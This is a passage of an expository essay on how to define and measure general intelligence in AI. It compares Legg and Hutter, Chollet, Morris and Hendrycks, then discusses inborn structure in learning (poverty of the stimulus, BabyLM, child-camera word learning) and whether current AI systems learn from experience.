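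This is a fair defence of using an uncomputable definition, but the choice of weights is harder to defend. K depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change it by up to the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter consider this difference small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 binary digits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

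*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that look for simple explanations. But someone choosing a machine for a hospital needs to know how well it works there, even if describing a hospital takes a long program.

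### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence tied to the tasks people care about. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he also argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a program's skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. One of his examples was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

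Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced. For a single task, his measure is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that neither practice nor the system's initial design supplies. Chollet averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value most. The figures below are invented.

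| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.40 ÷ 1.60 = 0.25 |
| Ready-made program | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.04 |

The two learners end up equally skilled, but the quick one scores four times as high because it needs only a fifth of the experience. The value for experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times. The ready-made program scores close to zero because its programmer had already done almost all the work.

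Chollet's full formula also uses the length of the shortest program, so nobody can compute it exactly either. As a practical test, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of one grid turning into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions of objects, goals, numbers and shapes, which Chollet thinks people are largely born with.

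*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. This doubt seems right, since an experienced doctor who is slow to learn new procedures may still reason very well about an unusual patient.

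### Morris and colleagues: performance and generality

Morris and colleagues rate machines by what they can do, regardless of how they came to do it. One axis of their grid is a scale of performance, and the other separates narrow from general systems. The grid's examples of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
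| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess program | None |

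To count as general, a system must reach a given level of performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition".

The scale is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many a machine must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%. Suppose a machine reaches the 95th percentile at 70 tasks out of 100 and does worse than an unskilled person at the other 30. It would be an Expert AGI if the pass mark were 60 tasks, but would not even reach the Emerging level if the pass mark were 90.

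### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults from this standard. They test ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests are related. Each ability contributes up to 10% to the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

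| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
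| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for these two models, so the 57% does not indicate how the systems of late 2026 would score.

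Users can partly make up for the model's zero in memory storage by including a long record of earlier work in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. They expect this one to fail on tasks that involve weeks of accumulated information.

Adding up the scores can hide a gap like this. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a total that penalises uneven abilities, under which GPT-5 scores about 24%. Multiplying the ten scores would give it zero. The right way to combine the scores depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and for many jobs strength elsewhere cannot make up for having no lasting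 memory.

The total also depends on how researchers divide the mind into abilities. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they include attention and social cognition and don't list mathematics or general knowledge separately. They treat memory as one faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval separately. If Hendrycks and colleagues merged these two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%.

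### The same four cases on each measure

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. A few cases show how much the verdict on a system depends on the measure. The LLM agent in this comparison is a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Legg and Hutter assessed Deep Blue, and Morris and colleagues classified the calculator and two chess programs. The other verdicts are what the definitions seem to imply.

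| Case | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very low | Zero, because it never learns | Level 0, narrow | About 1%, for fast arithmetic |
| Chess program | Very low | Close to zero if people wrote in its skill | Level 4 or 5, narrow | About 0% |
| Ten-year-old | Unknown, but probably far above both machines | High | About Level 1, general | Well below 100% |
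| 2026 LLM agent | Unknown | Depends on what counts as the learner | General, at a level that depends on the tasks | No published score |

All four measures exclude the calculator and the chess program from general intelligence. Their results differ most for the child. A ten-year-old can learn a new card game in a few minutes, which counts heavily on Chollet's measure. But she is worse than the median skilled adult at nearly everything, so Morris and colleagues' grid places her about level with ChatGPT in 2023. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, she would lose marks for calculus and history but gain some for storing new long-term memories, where GPT-5 gained none.

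Nobody would conclude that the child lacks general intelligence. The child rates low because both scales compare a system with an educated or skilled adult, which combines generality with a level of ability. This comparison is useful for judging which adult work a machine could do, but a machine could fall short of both standards and still have general intelligence.

How efficiently an LLM agent learns depends on what counts as the learner. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, so on his account the training process is the learner and the finished network is its product. A training process that needs trillions of tokens of text is a very inefficient learner by human standards. But a released agent can also learn from its current input, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a later version of Chollet's test.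 If the agent is the learner, its pretraining counts among its priors, and its efficiency depends on how much of the solution those priors already contain.

### Does general intelligence exist even in people?

Some critics think there is no single general intelligence to measure, even in people, so they doubt that any of these measures could succeed. The best evidence against them comes from psychometrics, the study of mental testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look as different as defining words and completing a pattern of shapes. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which he called *g*. Legg and Hutter's survey of the field reports that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing. Scores are also stable over time and predict academic performance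 well.

The correlations are real, but they do not show that one mechanism causes them. Chollet draws a comparison with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would probably all be correlated, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. That factor would reflect many things, such as lung capacity and muscle mass, rather than a single organ of fitness.

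In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if the mind consists of many independent parts. Suppose there are 100 independent mental processes of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor, although none of the 100 processes is general.

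Another difficulty is that *g* describes differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, scores would not differ and there would be no *g*, but people would still be able to think. For the same reason, *g* leaves out whatever all healthy people can do, such as expecting an object to stay where they put it. A machine may lack such an ability, and tests designed to tell people apart could easily miss that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by testing common sense.

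Abilities that go together in people may also be less closely linked in machines. Someone who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A high score in one ability is therefore weaker evidence of the others in a machine than in a person. Still, many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used for pretraining, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), both cited by Hendrycks and colleagues. If larger training runs improve most abilities at once, models' scores will have a general factor, even if no part of the network is responsible for general intelligence.

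Chollet also argues that human intelligence is much less general than it seems. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, a task similar to finding their way around. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They solve spatial puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

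Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result by giving simple environments more weight, but Chollet prefers to choose a range of tasks explicitly and to use human tasks. He considers general intelligence a matter of degree, always relative to such a range.

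These arguments rule out a perfectly general intelligence, and they make it unlikely that researchers could find *g* in the brain and copy it into a machine. But people can still learn a wide range of tasks. Chollet himself stresses that they learn to play the piano and do linear algebra, which evolution did not prepare them for. A machine that could learn an equally wide range of unfamiliar tasks would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, whether it used one mechanism or many.

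## How much must be built in before learning can start

People can learn the piano or linear algebra from a few years of lessons, and nobody thinks they start from nothing. The dispute is over how much structure a learner must start with to reach human abilities from a human amount of experience. Structure means anything that makes the learner favour some conclusions before it has evidence, such as expectations about objects, a rule for changing connections or the layout of a network. The amount of experience matters because, if a machine learns grammar from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, it does not follow that a child could learn it the same way.

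Turing hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism", but he wrote in 1950 that opinions may vary on how complex a child machine should be. He said one could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children, at least, could not learn the grammar of their language without a good deal of inborn structure for that purpose.

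### Why every learner needs some bias

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, as Legg and Hutter's sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 illustrated, and adding more examples does not solve this problem. Doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. Joining every pair of points on the edge of a circle with a straight line divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces for one to five points, but at most 31 for six. A learner that considered every fitting rule equally good could not make any predictions.

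Every learner needs some preference among rules, called an inductive bias. Neural networks have one too, because their design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers disagree about what kind of bias is enough. A general preference, such as one for simple rules, might be enough to learn everything, or a learner might need separate expectations about language, objects and other people.

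### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's argument is known as the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, describe it in terms that one can set out as follows:

1. A child hears a limited number of sentences, and infinitely many grammars are consistent with them.
2. These sentences are examples of what people say. They do not tell the child which other sentences would be wrong.
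3. Children nevertheless settle within a few years on grammars with the same complex rules.
4. Statistical learning from such examples could not pick out those rules.
5. Children must therefore be born with constraints, specific to language, on the grammars they consider. Chomsky called these constraints Universal Grammar.

English questions provide an example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that one makes a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", and the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The second rule is harder to state because it depends on the sentence's structure, not just its word order. Chomsky's followers hold that children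 adopt it even though they rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right.

Premise 1 is the number-sequence problem again. It is hard to deny, but it shows only that a child needs some bias, which need not be specific to language. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and large language models have refuted the strongest form of that premise. They have no built-in rules of grammar, yet they learn from examples to write grammatical English, including questions of this kind. However, they learn from vastly more examples than any child does. This leaves the narrower claim that a learner without inborn grammar could not learn a language from the amount of it that a child hears.

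### Physics, psychology and causes

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made the best-known case for building more into machines from the start in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, and it covers much more than grammar. They proposed that human-like learning depends on "start-up software" present early in life, and they concentrated on two parts of it.

Young infants show signs of intuitive physics. By two months, and perhaps earlier, they expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. At around six months they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to get through a barrier. Infants also show signs of intuitive psychology, the expectation that people and animals have goals and pursue them efficiently. At about three months, they begin to distinguish characters that hinder others from neutral ones.

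Lake and colleagues also argued that people learn by building causal models, or models of what causes what. Someone looking at a tower of wooden blocks can judge whether it will fall, and what would happen if the blocks were glued together or made of lead. A network that has learned only which towers fall may need new training for each of these cases. In 2016 researchers at Facebook trained a network called PhysNet on between 100,000 and 200,000 simulated scenes. It matched people at predicting whether small towers in real photographs would fall, but it could make only that kind of prediction.

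A similar argument applies to psychology. If A is moving towards a box and B blocks the way, B seems to be hindering A. But if the box contains something dangerous that A doesn't know about, B is helping A by blocking the way. A list of visual cues would need more and more exceptions for cases like this, whereas a model of what A and B want and believe handles them easily.

Lake and colleagues were explicitly neutral about where the start-up software comes from, although people often cite their work as an argument for innate knowledge. They claimed that the software has to be in place before a child or adult can learn a new task quickly. The evidence from infants fits that claim better than the claim that the software is present at birth, since a two-month-old has already had several hundred waking hours to watch objects.

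### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

Lake and colleagues used two tasks to show the gap between people and the machines of the time. The first was to learn new handwritten characters. The standard test of digit recognition supplied 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks made errors on 0.2% of new images, which was very close to human performance. A person, however, can learn to recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example, and can also draw new versions of it, divide it into strokes and invent other characters in the same style. Lake and two colleagues had made some progress in 2015 with a program that represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes, but it had a far more limited range of ways to combine strokes than people do.

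The second task was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to train a network called DQN on the game, and compared its performance with that of a professional games tester.

| Player | Time spent playing | Score, as a share of the tester's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | About 2 hours | 100% |
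| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved version (2016) | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| Same version | 116 hours | 19% |
| Same version | 231 hours | 46% |
| Same version | 924 hours | 83% |
| Further improved version (2016) | 924 hours | 96% |

Random play scores about 1.5%, so the improved network had learned almost nothing in two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched a couple of minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the tester's average within 15 to 20 minutes. Lake and colleagues added that a person could immediately switch to a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or barely beating a friend, while a network would need retraining.

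These figures are now out of date. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human scores on at least half of a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it still scored far below the human level on Frostbite. It learned a model of each game and used that model to plan, which supports the emphasis on models, but its developers had not built in any physics.

One of the paper's reviewers had objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human player brought years of experience to Frostbite while DQN started from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since they wanted machines that could use rich prior knowledge as people do. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency at the unfamiliar games in Chollet's later test suggests that they were right about the value of prior knowledge, and that training can supply it without anyone designing it by hand.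 But that training uses far more experience than a person has in a lifetime.

### A child's words and a language model's

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, estimate that children hear roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ words in early development, and that developers train many current LLMs on around 10¹² to 10¹³. The ratio therefore lies between

10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10,000 and 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1,000,000

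Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. At 10 million words a year, hearing 10¹² words would take 100,000 years. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to between 10 and 35 million by the age of five.

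The ratio does not show how much of the extra text a model needs, or what it needs that text for. Finding out requires training models on less text.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 the annual BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The usual test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues collected results from several years.

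| Test-taker | Training data | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual people | – | About 90% |
| People's pooled answers | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. It has no built-in grammar, yet it performs fairly close to the level of an individual person and did most of its learning within the first 10 million words.

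Models do much worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and did barely better than chance at forming questions. More data did not help with questions, at least up to 50 million words. Other small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not adopt the rule that depends on sentence structure.

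Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor prove that Universal Grammar is necessary. This seems right, because a failure by current networks cannot show that every learner without inborn grammar would fail, and even the networks that succeed get help that children do not. Many of the models went through their training text ten times, whereas a child hears a conversation once. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children rather than on other text, such as Wikipedia. If such speech does help children learn English, as some studies suggest, models and children learn in different ways.

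Models need less data to learn grammar than to learn other abilities. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They scored below both the Llama model and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. They also had too little data to develop robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from the prompt. Earlier research found that the circuits this requires form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is dozens of times more language than a five-year-old has heard, even though a five-year-old can learn a new game from a short explanation.

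The 2026 results are similar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track on 8 September. Their entry led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures. An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind it, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The ten models they compared scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, under rules that now limit how often a model may reread its text. The models scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best score in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, was 59.5%, where guessing gives about 50%.

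Scores from such small training sets need careful interpretation. Feng and Frank trained 144 small models, each on 100,000 words recorded in the home of one of 16 children. Every child's models predicted speech from that home better than speech from the others. About 95% of this advantage came from words that had not appeared in the training data, such as those used in only one household. Grammar scores barely depended on the home, and mixing speech from more homes did not clearly raise them. But 100,000 words is only about four days of listening at 10 million words a year, which may be too little to show whether this result matches the way children from different homes arrive at the same grammar.

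### Learning words from a child's camera

Children also see what people are talking about. If a ball is often in view when someone says "ball", a learner could work out the word's meaning by tracking which objects appear with which words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much could be learned this way, using 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

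Their model had one network for images and another for transcribed speech. Training brought the numerical codes for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and pushed the codes for mismatched pairs apart. In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right about 62% of the time with frames from the same child's recordings, and about 35% of the time with new photographs of objects on plain backgrounds. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models do not need as much input as they get to generalise meaningfully.

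This supports Turing's hope for one kind of learning, since the model had no built-in expectations about words. The achievement is limited, though. The 61 hours are about 1.5% of a child's waking hours in a year, but the model also had much less to learn than a child. It worked from written transcripts, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound, and the test covered only names for visible things. Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that the model also had trouble with objects in unfamiliar scenes. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with three children and seven times as much data. The method worked again, but accuracy varied between sets of recordings.

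A much larger study, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), located the difficulty more precisely, using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The researchers trained the network that processes images separately from the part of the model that links words to images. When the image network had learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures, the model matched words to pictures of 60 common objects with 81.6% accuracy. Accuracy was far lower when the image network had learned only from the children's videos. That network could sort the test pictures into categories almost perfectly, but it had more trouble with the cluttered scenes in which children hear words.

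Simple association therefore works well if the learner can already see well. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children's visual abilities come from evolution, experience or both. They found that only about a tenth of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. A model trained only on those utterances scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Toddlers can use a speaker's gaze and gestures to tell when speech refers to something visible, which is the sort of intuitive psychology Lake and colleagues had in mind.

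At age one, children know few of the test words, even though they have already had more hours of experience than the models. They then learn much faster during their second year, an acceleration the models don't show. Part of what a child needs to learn words may therefore develop during the first year rather than being present at birth.

### Evolution, the other senses and slow learning

Defenders of language models often reply that evolution has already given a child's brain a long training. In their view, pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is misleading. Turing made a related comparison between the structure of the child machine and hereditary material.

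This reply is partly right, but evolution can have passed on only a very compressed result. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, and only some of these affect the brain. That is about a thousandth of the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B's weights. Evolution could have supplied a way of learning, or expectations about objects and people, but not the contents of a library. Accepting the reply also means accepting that children do not start blank, which is much of what nativists, who believe in rich inborn structure, claim. The reply bears on whether a machine learns in a human-like way, but does not settle how well the machine can eventually perform.

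Another reply is that words are only a small part of a child's input. Children are awake for about 4,000 hours a year, and spend that time looking at things, handling them and getting answers from other people. This could explain how they know so much about the physical world from so few words, and why BabyLM models do so badly on tests of that knowledge. But adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. No entry in the 2024 challenge's track for images and text beat the organisers' own models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), and the only entry in 2025 did worse than the organisers' models. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education is possible without the usual senses if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. A text model has no such exchange with a teacher during pretraining.

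If children depend on this other input, a machine that learns from text alone does not learn as they do. It might still acquire the same knowledge from much more text, as LLMs have done with many everyday facts.

For human-level performance, the most important reply is that slow learning need not lead to lower ability. The networks that played Frostbite for 924 hours were very inefficient by human standards, but the best of them nearly matched the professional. Language models need thousands of times more words than a child, but have still proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Where data is plentiful, or a program can generate practice problems and check the answers, poor sample efficiency makes training more expensive but does not limit what the machine can eventually do.

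That defence fails where data is scarce. A machine cannot read a trillion words in a language that has only a few books, or practise a million times on a disease that doctors have seen in twenty patients. To match a human specialist in such cases, it has to learn a lot from a few examples, which requires prior knowledge. Nobody has to build that knowledge in by hand, because the machine can draw on what it learned elsewhere.

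## Whether current AI systems learn from experience

Language models get most of the knowledge they bring to a new task from records of what people have done. When Turing asked in 1947 for a machine that could learn from experience, he meant one that improves because of what happens to it. Current systems do some of this too, but how much depends on whose experience counts and how long the learning has to last.

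### One agent on Monday and Friday

Suppose a company asks an LLM agent to issue refunds in the company's own order software, which the model has not encountered before. On Monday the agent enters a £600 refund. The screen shows "saved", but the customer gets no money. After several attempts, the agent finds that refunds over £500 need a manager's code, which must be entered on a different screen. On Friday the company owes another customer a £700 refund.

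Pretraining changed the model's weights long before Monday. From manuals, forum posts and code, the model learned how order software usually works, and that companies often want a manager to approve large payments. This general knowledge helps it guess what has gone wrong, but doesn't include anything about the box on the other screen.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's weights before Monday, using the model's own experience. The model attempted tasks in practice software, and the training program strengthened whatever behavior led to success. The agent may have learned this way to check that a change has taken effect. The weights keep that habit but lose most of the detail of the attempts that produced it. Monday's failed refunds are also trial and error, but they don't change the weights, which developers normally freeze at release.

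During Monday's session, the agent learns from the failed attempts in its context. Once it has worked out the rule, it handles large refunds correctly until the session ends. It then loses that knowledge unless it has saved a note. With a note, it can issue Friday's refund on the first attempt, but it will still lack anything it left out, and the note will preserve any misunderstanding from Monday.

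A system capable of continual learning could instead store the information about the code on Monday by adjusting its weights. On Friday it could use that information without looking it up, as it does with English grammar, but the adjustment might also have made it worse at something else.

| Source of learning | What changes | What the agent has on Friday | What it lacks or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
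| Other people's records | Weights, before release | General knowledge of order software | Anything particular to this company |
| Its own trial and error in training | Weights, before release | Habits that earned rewards | Most details of the attempts |
| The current input | Context, and any saved notes | Only what it wrote down | The rest of Monday |
| Lasting change to the model during use | Weights, after release | The rule about the code | Possibly some older knowledge |

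Saved notes make the last two rows harder to tell apart. People rely on notebooks too, and the learning machine Turing outlined in 1951 would keep an indexed record of everything it had said and done. Notes work well for a rule like the one about refunds. They work less well when the agent has to find the right one among thousands, or when practice has produced a skill that is hard to write down.

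### Is reward enough?

Some researchers think that trial and error could in principle produce every ability that people have. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that one can understand intelligence as serving "the maximisation of reward". Lecture slides from McGill University, where one of the paper's authors teaches, present it as a thought experiment about whether a single aim could replace the separate problems of perception, language and so on. The argument runs roughly as follows:

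1. A reward can express any goal. It is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn a lot of reward.
3. An agent that does maximise its reward there will therefore have those abilities.
4. A sufficiently powerful learner can come to maximise reward by trial and error.
5. Reward is therefore enough to produce general intelligence.

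Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. At first it needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it would benefit from understanding how tides move pebbles along a beach, persuading people to help, and eventually building a company that collects pebbles. Even a trivial reward could call for a wide range of abilities, as long as the world contains enough ways to earn it.

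*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) rejects the use of a single number as the reward. For example, a company may want its refund agent to be fast and to avoid paying fraudsters. With a single reward, the company has to decide in advance how much each goal counts, perhaps by making one fraudulent payment as bad as fifty slow refunds. If its priorities later change, an agent that has learned only about the combined total may have to learn again, while an agent that tracks speed and fraud separately can apply the new priorities at once. This is a good reason to use several rewards, especially where human values conflict, but a weaker reason to doubt that a single reward could produce intelligence, since an agent with fixed priorities might still be very capable.

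Critics also question the link between reward and abilities. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that its defenders offered no specific evidence. Reward can explain why a squirrel hides nuts for the winter, but it can equally explain why a squirrel steals nuts from others. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that maximising reward cannot account for knowledge, language, imitation and several other abilities. For example, a child may remember an overheard word even though nobody rewarded the child for learning it. Silver and colleagues could answer that knowing words brings reward later, but that may explain only why the ability is useful, not how the child learned the word.

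The practical difficulty is with learning by trial and error. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and it could be an enormous amount. Suppose a refund takes 12 correct clicks, and the software offers 20 choices at each step. Only one sequence works out of

20¹² ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁵

An agent trying a thousand sequences of clicks a second would take about 130,000 years to try them all. It would receive no reward to learn from until it found the right one, and Turing's limit on how much a reward can convey makes this worse. An agent that already knows how similar software usually works might narrow the choice to two plausible clicks at each step. That would leave 2¹² = 4,096 sequences, which would take about four seconds to try. Reward may be enough given unlimited experience, but otherwise an agent also needs prior knowledge to narrow its search.

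### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in an April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", that learning from human data was approaching its limits. They wrote that developers had already used most of the best text, and that a system that imitates people will struggle to discover things no person knows. An agent that acts can keep producing new data, which become more demanding as the agent improves. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more. A proof checker accepted or rejected each step.

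Silver and Sutton wanted to extend this method beyond mathematics. Their agents would learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations, and would act through computers, sensors and machines. Rewards would come from measured results instead of a person's opinion of whether the agent's advice looked good. A fitness adviser, for example, could be rewarded based on the user's heart rate and sleep. The agents would also plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and might come to reason in ways quite unlike human language.

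Results in mathematics since then support the claim that a system can go beyond its human data, at least where a program can check the answers. In the rest of life, results take longer to arrive. A fitness plan may take three months to show an effect, and by then the user may also have changed jobs or caught flu. An agent that serves millions of people could collect many such results at once, but each would still be slow to arrive and hard to interpret.

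In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further and argued that LLMs are a bad starting point because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. This is only partly right, because a great deal of text records what happened when somebody did something. A model trained on thousands of bug reports has learned about the consequences of other people's actions. Sutton also said that LLMs have no goal in the world, so no event can show that they chose the wrong words. That describes pretraining well but reinforcement learning poorly, because an agent that writes a program in training gets a lower reward if the program fails to run.

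Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in an October 2025 essay, "Animals vs Ghosts". Sutton had used animals as the model for a learning machine, but Karpathy pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, which it could not have learned by moving its legs at random. He regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, one that gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

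An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek supports Karpathy's view. In January 2025 the company reported training a pretrained model by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Trial and error accounted for most of the final score, but there were successes to reinforce from the beginning because the pretrained model could already solve about one problem in six.

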